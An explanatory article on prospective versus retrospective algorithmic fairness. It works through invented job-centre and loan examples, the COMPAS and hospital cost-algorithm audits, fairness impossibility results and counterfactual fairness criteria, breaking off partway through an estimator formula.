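# Prospective and retrospective algorithmic fairness: judging a decision system by its records or by its forecast effects

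## What is the difference between judging an algorithm by past data and by its future effects?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer models treat people and groups fairly when organisations rely on them to make decisions. Courts consult such models about bail, banks about loans, employers about applicants and public agencies about who gets help. Since the mid-2010s researchers have mostly tested models' predictions on recorded data, for instance by comparing error rates for men and women, an approach called retrospective fairness. More recently, some researchers have argued that this is not enough, and that anyone introducing a model should also forecast how its use will affect people's jobs, credit or liberty. This approach is called prospective fairness.

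### One score, two policies

A job centre, for example, might record the gender, schooling and work history of each person who registers as unemployed. A model trained on earlier clients' data uses these details to calculate a risk score, which estimates the person's chance of staying unemployed for a long time. A caseworker consults the score when deciding who gets a place on a training course. The centre's capacity, the number of places it can offer, is smaller than the number of clients.

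The score is a prediction, the offer or refusal of a place is a decision, and whether the client later finds work is the outcome. Zezulka (2023), in *Fairness After Intervention*, warns that formal accounts of fairness tend to conflate predictions with decisions, and that the stock examples encourage this. For instance, a college could use a model that predicts which students will graduate in four years to decide who needs a tutor, even though admitting the predicted graduates seems the obvious use.

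Officials who agree on a risk score can use it in opposite ways. In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) call these officials doves and hawks. Doves give training first to the people at highest risk, while hawks consider the same people hopeless cases and withhold training from them for efficiency. Both approaches have counterparts in practice. The employment service of Flanders, in Belgium, has used its scores to help caseworkers decide whom to contact first, starting with those at higher risk. Austria's service proposed to sort the newly unemployed into good, middling and bad prospects and concentrate support on the middle group, arguing that courses are expensive and would do little for people at either end.

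Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, worked out the effects of different policies in a small invented job centre. Half the clients are women. Caring duties add 30 percentage points to a client's chance of long-term unemployment, and 60% of the women have them, compared with 20% of the men. A good education and a training course each take 20 points off. Gender has no effect of its own. The centre has training places for 40% of its clients and at first assigns them at random. It then fits a model to the resulting records and considers two rules for assigning places. One gives them to the clients with the highest model scores, and the other draws lots among clients with middling scores.

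| Who gets training | Women trained | Men trained | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gender gap | All clients long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients drawn at random | 40% | 40% | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 50% |
| Highest risk first | 60% | 20% | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 50% |
| Middling risk only | 29% | 56% | 58% | 41% | 17 points | 49% |

The course helps everyone equally in this model, so the difference comes entirely from who gets a place. The figure of 17 is partly an accident of where the upper cut-off falls. The rule excludes women with care duties and little schooling but admits men in the same position, although their true risk is identical. Excluding those men too, while still training 40% of clients, would leave a gap of about 15 points, so the direction of the result would not change. Both rules use the same predictive model, so examining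 its predictions could not have distinguished one rule from the other.

### What the usual tests measure

Write $A$ for a person's group, $Y=1$ for the outcome the model predicts (here, long-term unemployment), $R$ for the score, and $\hat Y=1$ for a score above some cut-off, which flags the person as high-risk. Statistical parity requires predictions to be distributed alike in each group. For a yes-or-no flag, that means flagging the same share of women as of men:

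$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

Equal opportunity concerns only the people who turned out to have the outcome. The model must have flagged the same share of them in each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=1)$$

Equalised odds extends this to the people who did not have the outcome, so that both the true positive rate and the false positive rate match across groups:

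$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=1),\quad y\in\{0,1\}$$

Calibration starts from the score instead. Of all the people with a score of 0.7, 70% should go on to have the outcome, in every group:

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=a)=r$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds. They framed equal opportunity around a desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. In the job centre, the predicted outcome is bad, and whether a flag helps or harms the client depends on whether doves or hawks are in charge.

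In the invented job centre, with the cut-off where the highest-risk rule puts it, the flag falls on everyone with care duties. That means 60% of the women and 20% of the men, so statistical parity fails. Among clients who stayed unemployed under the old random system, the flag picks out 73% of the women and 31% of the men, so equal opportunity fails. Among those who did not stay unemployed, it wrongly marks 44% of the women and 11% of the men, so equalised odds fails on both rates. Only the check closest to calibration gives equal results, since 68% of flagged clients stayed unemployed among both women and men. Yet a centre that trains exactly the flagged clients cuts the gender gap by two thirds, and the women it wrongly flags get training they might have managed without.

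Philosophers have made the same point about scores that predict reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry observes that wrongly marking more Black than white inmates as risky seems unfair if the mark keeps them locked up, but not if it gets them into beneficial services.

Hardt and colleagues call their tests "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome. This is practical because outsiders often have no other information when the formula and the training data are secret. But the tests do not take the decision into account. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, similarly notes that most group fairness criteria compare decision rates or error rates and leave out what happens to people afterwards.

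### How using a score changes outcomes

A potential outcome, written $Y^d$, is what would happen to a person under decision $d$, whether or not anyone takes that decision. For a client who got no course, the centre's records contain $Y^0$ but not $Y^1$. The treatment effect is the difference between $Y^1$ and $Y^0$, for one person or on average for a group. In the invented centre, the course lowers the chance of long-term unemployment by 20 points. A risk score instead estimates how similar clients fared under whatever mix of decisions prevailed when the centre collected its data.

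Estimating treatment effects from ordinary records requires a strong assumption called unconfoundedness, which is that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. This is written $Y^d \perp D \mid A, X$, where $Y^d$ is the outcome a person would have under decision $d$, $D$ is the decision actually made, $A$ is the person's group, $X$ is the other recorded features, and $\perp$ means statistical independence. If caseworkers gave courses to clients who seemed keen but did not record keenness, and keen clients would have done better anyway, the courses will look more effective than they are.

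Performativity is the power of a prediction, once people use it, to change the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it forecast. They also give modern examples. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, which makes the prediction less accurate. Sometimes the change is the goal, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out for medicine, where a doctor wants a timely prediction of illness in order to prevent it.

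While the job centre gave out training places at random, 72% of the women with care duties and little schooling stayed unemployed, so a well-fitted model will score them at about that level. Their unemployment rate rises to 80% under the middling-risk rule, which gives them no training, and falls to 60% under the highest-risk rule, which trains them all. An analyst checking the unchanged model a few years later would find its scores too low under the first rule and too high under the second. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) showed in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that, for related reasons, a model that passes a fairness test on its training data can fail the same test in use, even if the population hasn't changed.

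### The two approaches defined

Zezulka and Genin set out the contrast with two causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one variable influences another. In the diagram for the time before deployment, group and features determine the score, and the caseworker's decision influences the outcome. No arrow leads from the score to the decision, because the model exists but nobody acts on it yet. Deployment adds that one arrow. Since decisions already affect outcomes, the score now has a route to them as well:

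- Before: $(A,X)\rightarrow R$ and, separately, $D\rightarrow Y$
- After: $(A,X)\rightarrow R\rightarrow D\rightarrow Y$

Both lines omit the other influences on decisions and outcomes. In textbook causal analysis, an intervention usually means fixing a variable at some value and deleting the arrows that lead into it. Introducing an algorithm adds an arrow, so the researchers treat it as an intervention on the structure itself.

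A retrospective test examines the situation before deployment. In their notation, it checks some property $\varphi(P_{\text{pre}},G_{\text{pre}},M)$, where $P$ is the joint distribution of all five variables, $G$ is the causal diagram and $M$ is a measure of how similar two people are. Statistical parity and the other three criteria above need only $P$. Causal definitions of fairness also use $G$, for example by requiring that every path from gender to the score pass through acceptable intermediate causes. Individual fairness uses $M$ and requires similar scores for similar people. An auditor can check any of these before the centre starts using the model to help make decisions.

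Prospective fairness requires a comparison:

$$\varphi(P_{\text{pre}},G_{\text{pre}},M)\quad\text{with}\quad\varphi(P_{\text{post}},G_{\text{post}},M)$$

Here $\varphi$ measures an inequality that matters in the setting. In the job centre it could be the gender gap in long-term unemployment, $P(Y=1\mid A=1)-P(Y=1\mid A=0)$, with $A=1$ for women. Its present value, 12 points, comes from the records. Its later value, 4 or 17 points, has to be forecast, which requires an assumption about how caseworkers will use the scores.

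Zezulka and Genin deliberately leave the choice of $\varphi$ open. They deny that there is a single correct measure of inequality, or even one right way to trade off several, and ask only for a good-faith effort to anticipate changes in the relevant ones. Zezulka had earlier suggested candidates including how strongly membership of a disadvantaged group predicts bad outcomes and how far relevantly similar people end up with similar outcomes. Because the measure is left open, officials who have forecasts for each rule still have to choose between them. In the table above, the highest-risk rule produces the smallest gender gap, partly by raising men's long-term unemployment from 44% to 48%, while the middling-risk rule produces a slightly lower overall rate than the alternatives.

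Other recent papers use different measures. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) separates fairness in actions, such as equal access to training, from fairness in the outcomes those actions cause, and notes that equalising the first need not equalise the second. In the invented job centre, 40% of each gender was in training at the start, but outcomes still differed by 12 points. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) requires the groups' mean scores after deployment to differ by at most a chosen amount $\alpha$. This limit is easier to enforce than a comparison with the status quo, but a policy can meet it while widening a small gap. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) evaluates the same policies on data from before deployment and on the data each policy would produce. A fairer policy that looks costly to the decision-maker on the earlier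 data can do at least as well on both cost and fairness on the later data, provided its effects on the population make up for the initial cost without eliminating its advantage in fairness.

### Where the terms come from

The terms "retrospective fairness" and "prospective fairness" are recent. Zezulka, of the University of Tübingen, contrasted them in a short workshop paper in June 2023, where he asked what he called the "naive" question of how society will change once an agency acts on a model's predictions. He and his colleague Konstantin Genin developed the idea in the two papers they wrote together.

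The worry behind it is that models will reproduce or deepen the inequalities in their training data, which is also the reason researchers on algorithmic fairness usually give for their work. Austria's proposal shows how that could happen. Its model included a feature for care obligations that lowered a person's predicted chance of finding work and, by design, applied only to women. Its defenders said this reflected the "harsh reality" of who does the caring. If the agency then withholds support from people with poor prospects, care duties disadvantage women twice, first in finding work and then in getting help to find it. Zezulka and Genin argue that tests on the score cannot show whether women would in fact lose jobs as a result. They point to simple models in which fairness constraints on predictions leave a disadvantaged group worse off, and their own later simulation with Swiss records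 found wider gender gaps with such constraints than without them.

### Studying a system after deployment

A retrospective fairness test, in the sense used here, examines a model's predictions on data that predate its use. A researcher who returns to the job centre two years after deployment to check whether training places went to the right people is also looking back in time, but is testing the model's effects. That study belongs with the prospective approach, as a check on its forecasts.

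Studying a working system does not guarantee learning about its effects, either. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, tracked shortlisting rates for men and women each year from 2017 to 2022. Employers supplied no data on what happened after shortlisting, so the auditors could compare whom the agency put forward but could not see who got the job.

Even with outcome data, a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the algorithm's effect with the effects of other changes, such as a recession. Zezulka and Genin therefore recommend that agencies design algorithmic policies from the start so that they can be evaluated later, for example by assigning some course places by lottery. Clients who won a place would then differ only by chance from those who didn't, so the difference in their later employment would estimate the course's effect.

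## What can a fairness test on past data show?

A forecast for the job centre depends on assumptions about how caseworkers will use the score and how much the training course helps. An auditor who tests the model on old records does not usually need these assumptions. She counts cases using each person's group, score and recorded outcome, and anyone with the same file can repeat the count. Because the scores come straight from the model, before any caseworker has acted on them, she can take a bad result to the company that built the model.

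The two best-known audits of this kind examined American risk scores, one for courts and one for hospitals.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates it largely from a questionnaire that defendants answer after arrest. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which used two years of scores that its reporters obtained from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Of the 18,610 people in the data, the reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, when it mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release. They matched names and birth dates to court records up to April 2016, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as a flag.

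The reporters believed they had two full years of follow-up for 7,214 people. The results for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

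ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that the score was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones not to have been flagged. Northpointe defended the score with the last row, arguing that a flag meant about the same thing for either race. Other critics checked the full scale and found it calibrated, meaning that people with equal scores reoffended about equally often. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed all these findings from the same data. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its error rates were unequal wherever she put the cut-off, including at the higher level that some critics preferred.

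ProPublica also released its data, and many researchers had used the file before Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their scores and found a serious mistake. The file included people scored after 1 April 2014, less than two years before the records ended. ProPublica had dropped those recent defendants who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. Without those 998, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the share of flagged people who reoffended also falls. The false positive rate doesn't change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate barely changes, so the finding about error rates still holds.

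Statisticians still use the Broward data to try out new audit methods. In any sample, a gap between groups may be due to chance, and a real gap may be too small to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, have the auditor choose in advance the largest gap she would tolerate, $\epsilon_0$, and then test

$$H_0:\ 0\le\epsilon_G\le\epsilon_0\quad\text{against}\quad H_1:\ \epsilon_G>\epsilon_0$$

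where $\epsilon_G$ is the amount by which group $G$ does worse than a benchmark, such as the average for everyone. One version is for formal accusations, and in large samples it limits the chance of a false one to a level the auditor sets, such as 5%. Another is for early warnings and accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer real violations. Either way, the auditor needs only a set of records held back from training.

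### Why one score cannot pass both tests

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute wanted things that no realistic score could have provided together. An invented example with two groups of 100 defendants shows why. A model gives each defendant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In each group, 80% of those scored 0.8 and 20% of those scored 0.2 reoffend, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The groups differ only in how many people are at high risk.

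| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 | 50 people, 40 reoffend | 20 people, 16 reoffend |
| Score of 0.2 | 50 people, 10 reoffend | 80 people, 16 reoffend |
| Base rate (share of the group who reoffend) | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50, or 80% | 16 of 32, or 50% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 68, or 6% |

Now suppose a different model had group A's error rates in both groups. In group B it would flag 80% of the 32 people who reoffend and 20% of the 68 who don't, or about 39 people. Only 65% of those would reoffend, compared with 80% of the people it flagged in group A. Flagged people would therefore have a different chance of reoffending in each group, even though the error rates matched, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat them differently according to their group.

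Chouldechova gives the general relationship. If $p$ is the base rate, $\text{PPV}$ the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and $\text{TPR}$ and $\text{FPR}$ the true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

When two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless every flag is correct or every flag is wrong.

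Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of values. Instead of error rates they used average scores. People who have the outcome should average the same score, call it $x$, in each group, and people who don't should average the same score $y$. If the model is also calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate, so

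$$p\,x+(1-p)\,y=p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{y}{1-x}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, but the right side differs whenever their base rates do. When the base rates differ, the only solution is perfect prediction, with $x=1$ and $y=0$, which makes the first equation true for any base rate. Even a score that almost meets all three conditions requires almost perfect prediction or almost equal base rates.

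The proof applies however the scores are produced, so it covers a judge's private estimates as well as Northpointe's software. Because the base rates were 51% and 39%, any imperfect score on which a flag meant the same for both races had to have unequal error rates. The inequality ProPublica found therefore does not by itself show that Northpointe built its model badly.

But calibration doesn't show that a model is fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants, so it scores everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If applicants of different races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. The records may also be skewed. Police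 arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially minor ones such as drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate how often Black defendants will offend. Checking its predictions against more arrest records would not reveal the problem.

The impossibility result also leaves open what happens to people, because it contains no decisions. Chouldechova had to add one in order to say anything about harm. She imagined a court that gives flagged defendants a long sentence, $t_{\max}$, and everyone else a short one, $t_{\min}$. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants is then

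$$(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\,(\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{white}})$$

With the Broward error rates and a ten-month difference between the sentences, Black defendants in this position would serve about two months more on average. A court that used the same flag to offer support would reverse the gap, as with the job centre's doves and hawks. Zezulka and Genin complain that theorems like these give the field "an air of tragedy". The conflict is between properties of predictions, and they see no reason why an accurate prediction should prevent a fairer distribution of jobs or liberty.

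### Cost as a stand-in for need

The hospital audit found a fault that was easier to identify. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

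The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, and its cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 on average and white patients \$4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues then repeated the calibration test using health instead of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

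This happened because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about \$1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are. To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

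They also trained three new models on the same records, changing only the predicted outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors had corrected little of the original problem, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores.

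The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the rest of the model but having it predict a mixture of health and cost. This change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and they and the company planned to build on it in a later version. US senator Wyden (2024) identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. According to the civil liberties group NYCLU, New York State officials asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory.

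This went about as well as a historical audit can. The audit found the fault and its cause, the maker confirmed both, and the repair needed no new theory of fairness. Such an audit doesn't always need this much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study with the same kind of cost data, used 1,024 patient records to compare possible outcomes and identify the less biased one.

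But someone had to think of checking the scores against health. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the cost model would have passed a conventional validity check. An audit in Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) therefore begins by working out what an ideal algorithm would predict, before looking at what the existing one does.

The hospital audit also had to consider whether the care programme had changed patients' health. High scorers were more likely to enter the programme, and if it had quickly made them healthier, their later records would have understated how ill they had been. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. Such checks require much less than estimating how much the programme helps each patient, but they show that a test on past data can't always ignore what people did with the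 score.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, mentions a few other cases in which scrutiny led to changes. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool after finding gender bias in it, and a British police force altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He thinks such successes are rare. Companies that sell hiring software advertise the bias audits they have passed but offer little evidence that their products can predict job performance. An audit of error rates by race or gender would not catch a tool that is equally useless for everyone. He thinks fairness metrics are at best diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory system, and that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

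### Similar people and improper paths

All the tests so far compare groups, whereas individual fairness compares people. If $M(i,j)$ measures how different two people are, its rule of similar scores for similar people is usually written

$$|R(i)-R(j)|\le M(i,j)\quad\text{for every pair } i,j$$

The hard part is choosing $M$. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a client with ten unbroken years of work is similar to one who worked for eight and spent two caring for a parent. Once $M$ is chosen, an auditor can check the rule by feeding pairs of clients into the model. She doesn't need to know what happened to the clients or what a caseworker would do.

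Causal fairness concerns the reasons for a score. Under one version, a score is fair if the person would have received the same score had they belonged to another group. Another version allows group membership to affect the score only through acceptable paths. Under this version, the fairness of the job centre's model depends on whether caring duties are an acceptable reason to rate someone a worse prospect.

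Unlike counting, these tests require a causal diagram, which people can disagree about. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment (2025)* applies such a test to the Broward data, with race, sex and age as the protected attributes and the COMPAS score as the outcome. The number of prior offences might lie on the path from those attributes to the score, or it might need to be treated as a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading association. The researchers had to work out the causal structure before they could estimate how much of the association was direct.

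Both kinds of test therefore belong to the stage before deployment, since they concern how a person's characteristics become a score, which a developer can examine as soon as the model exists. Zezulka and Genin expect the results to hold up fairly well after launch. Similar people will keep getting similar scores as long as the measure of similarity stays the same, and no improper path will appear as long as the causes of the score do not change. But Zezulka and Genin object that the tests are "not probative" of whether an inequality in jobs will grow, because jobs depend on what happens after the score. A job centre with a cut-off of 0.60 could give similar clients scores of 0.59 and 0.61, satisfy individual fairness, and send only one of them on the course.

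### The missing decision

COMPAS and the hospital software were already in use when the auditors examined them, so there were real decisions to study. But the main tests compared scores with later arrests, costs or illnesses, and did not estimate what difference the scores had made. The Broward table doesn't record whether judges released or detained each defendant, so it can't show whether judges who saw the scores detained more Black defendants than they would have otherwise, or whether detention caused people to lose their jobs or made them more likely to reoffend.

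The hospital study came closer, because it looked at who entered the programme. But the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% is a change in who would get a place, and it doesn't measure the effect on anyone's health. That effect depends on how much the programme would help the sicker Black patients who gained places and how much the healthier white patients would lose by giving them up. Obermeyer and colleagues describe finding the patients who would benefit most as a causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that those with the greatest needs will gain the most. Their audit showed that cost was a poor measure of need, but to test that assumption they would have had to estimate the programme's effect on patients at different levels of illness.

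## Why can a model that passes a fairness test fail it once in use?

Many fairness tests compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, which depend partly on officials' decisions. Once officials consult the model, they decide differently and the outcomes change, so the same predictions can pass a test one year and fail it the next. Mishler and Dalmasso, researchers at J.P. Morgan, set out the argument formally in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*.

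### How decisions get into the test results

They first assume that the records show $Y^1$ for an applicant who got a loan and $Y^0$ for one who didn't. Let $W$ stand for everything about a person that influences both the decision and the outcome, recorded or not. Among people with the same $W$, the share who have the outcome at time $t$ is

$$P_t(Y=1\mid W)=(1-\pi_t(W))\,\mu_0(W)+\pi_t(W)\,\mu_1(W)$$

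Here $\pi_t$ is the share who get the loan, $\mu_0$ is the share who would have the outcome without the loan, and $\mu_1$ is the share who would have the outcome with it.

They also assume that the population's features and its responses to a loan stay the same, so $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ have no $t$. Only $\pi_t$ can change, and an organisation introduces a model to change it. If the loan affects the outcome, changing the approval rate changes the outcome rate, and can also change error rates and predictive values. For instance, if a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, the defendant has no chance to reoffend while in custody, so an auditor who looks only at reoffending will count the score as a false alarm.

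### The loan example

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate this with invented data on home loans. They divide applicants by sex into group 0, where 80% have high incomes, and group 1, where 60% do. Lenders approve 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income ones, whatever their sex. Without a loan, 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners within a set period. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by ten, which raises those figures to 98% and 81%.

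One of their models uses only income. In effect, it predicts that high-income applicants will become homeowners and that low-income applicants won't. Before deployment, the share of low-income applicants who become homeowners is

$$0.7\times0.30+0.3\times0.81\approx0.45$$

A negative prediction is therefore right about 55% of the time in both groups. Positive predictions are also equally reliable in both groups, so the model satisfies equality of predictive values, a criterion closely related to calibration.

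Lenders then start using the predictions to help group 1, which has lower incomes, by approving more of its applicants with negative predictions. Mishler and Dalmasso simulate increases in the approval rate of up to about 60 percentage points. If approval rises from 30% to 90%, the share of these applicants who become homeowners rises to $0.1\times0.30+0.9\times0.81\approx0.76$, so a negative prediction is right only 24% of the time.

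| | Group 0, before and after | Group 1, before | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income applicants approved | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Low-income applicants who become homeowners | 45% | 45% | 76% |
| Negative predictions that prove right | 55% | 55% | 24% |
| All applicants who become homeowners | 84% | 75% | 87% |

The model now fails the test by 31 points. But the last row, calculated from the same figures, shows that group 1 went from about ten points behind in home ownership to slightly ahead, which anyone who wanted to close the ownership gap would welcome. The negative predictions became less accurate because lenders gave those applicants loans.

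The other model is a random number unrelated to income, sex or home ownership. It gives 31% of applicants a positive prediction, and it satisfies equalised odds because it is equally uninformative about everyone. Suppose lenders approve every applicant in group 1 who gets a positive prediction and change nothing else. The false positive rate falls from 31% to about 14% in group 1 but stays at 31% in group 0, so the model no longer satisfies equalised odds. The random number also becomes slightly informative about group 1, because the loans make its positive predictions more likely to come true.

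### Passing does not guarantee failing

Mishler and Dalmasso prove that the error rates and predictive values can change, and point out that a fair model becomes unfair if these change by different amounts in the two groups. Later papers describe this result as stronger than it is. In their 2023 paper, Zezulka and Genin write that passing such a test at training "virtually ensures" failing it after deployment, and also that it "entails" failing. In their 2024 paper, they use only the stronger word, "entails".

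The loan example becomes a counterexample if lenders raise approval to 90% for low-income applicants in both groups. Negative predictions are then right 24% of the time in both groups, and the income model still passes the fairness test.

Exact equality is easily lost, though. If lenders approve everyone with a positive prediction from the random-number model, the true positive rate becomes 33% in group 0 and 35% in group 1 because the groups have different incomes. Equalised odds then fails, even though lenders applied the same rule to both groups. But an auditor who had decided in advance to tolerate small gaps might reasonably ignore this one. Some drift is likely after most deployments. Whether it matters depends on its size, which can't be determined from the propositions alone.

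Statistical parity still holds once the model is in use, because it doesn't involve the outcome. If the population and the model stay the same, the model flags the same share of each group as before. According to Zezulka and Genin, Berk and colleagues recommend statistical parity for this reason. Zezulka and Genin reply that requiring it reduces accuracy, which can undermine even a well-meant policy. Parity can also fail if people change their features to get a better score.

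Other kinds of change affect different tests. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in some groups while its symptoms stay the same. Equalised odds still holds exactly, because the model recognises the same share of ill patients as before. Statistical parity can fail, because more illness in one group means more flags there. Error rates change when a hospital treats the patients its model flags. Treatment prevents illness mainly among those patients, so the people who still fall ill are disproportionately the ones the model missed.

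*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes training models to stay fair for any mix of groups. This wouldn't have helped the lenders, because their applicants stayed the same.

### Testing against a potential outcome

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose replacing the recorded outcome with the one a person would have had without the intervention. Equalised odds becomes

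$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y^0=y,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y^0=y,A=1),\quad y\in\{0,1\}$$

One example is a school that tutors pupils who are likely to fail an exam. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose a model predicts perfectly who would fail without a tutor. Some of the boys it flags pass because of the tutoring, and an ordinary fairness test counts them as false positives. The model then seems biased against boys, although its false positive rate is zero for both sexes when judged by $Y^0$, the outcome without tutoring.

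This differs from causal criteria based on the score a person would have received in another group. A girl may be likely to fail because her parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Coston and colleagues point out that treating her as if she had always been male could deny her a tutor she needs. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), which adjusts existing models to satisfy the new version of equalised odds, makes a similar objection about child protection, where call screeners need to know a child's actual risk rather than the risk the same child would have faced growing up as a member of another race.

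Mishler and Dalmasso recommend these criteria because a model that meets them before deployment still meets them afterwards. Under their assumptions, lenders can change who gets a loan but not what would happen to an applicant without one. In the loan example, 30% of low-income applicants would become homeowners without a loan. Judged by what would happen without a loan, a negative prediction is therefore right 70% of the time in both groups, both before and after deployment.

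Correcting a model to be fair on recorded outcomes can make it less fair on $Y^0$, the outcome each person would have without help. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risk of a bad outcome without help. Receiving help cut a person's risk by 90%, but 71% of group 1 received it and only 40% of group 0. Their model was equally accurate about $Y^0$ in both groups. Its average errors on recorded outcomes differed between the groups by at most two points, and they applied a standard correction to remove that difference. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without help, the average risk score then fell from 0.50 in both groups to 0.42 in group 1 and 0.36 in group 0. The correction made group 0, which already received less help, appear to need it less than group 1. Coston and colleagues also prove that equality on recorded outcomes carries over to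 $Y^0$ only under a balance condition, which they think is unlikely to hold in practice.

Researchers tested the approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their model predicted whether someone would call again about the same child within six months if the county did not investigate. Against the recorded outcomes, the model seemed badly calibrated by race, because Black families' cases were more likely to be investigated and an investigation lowered the risk of another call. Against estimates of $Y^0$, the outcome without an investigation, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families.

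Those estimates depend on three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** each recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision the person received, and decisions about other people don't affect it.
- **Unconfoundedness for $Y^0$:** nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and $Y^0$, which nobody can test from the records themselves.
- **Weak positivity:** every kind of person had some chance of going without the intervention.

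Given these, the researchers estimate the average of $Y^0$ as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat s_0(X_i)+\frac{1-D_i}{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat s_0(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

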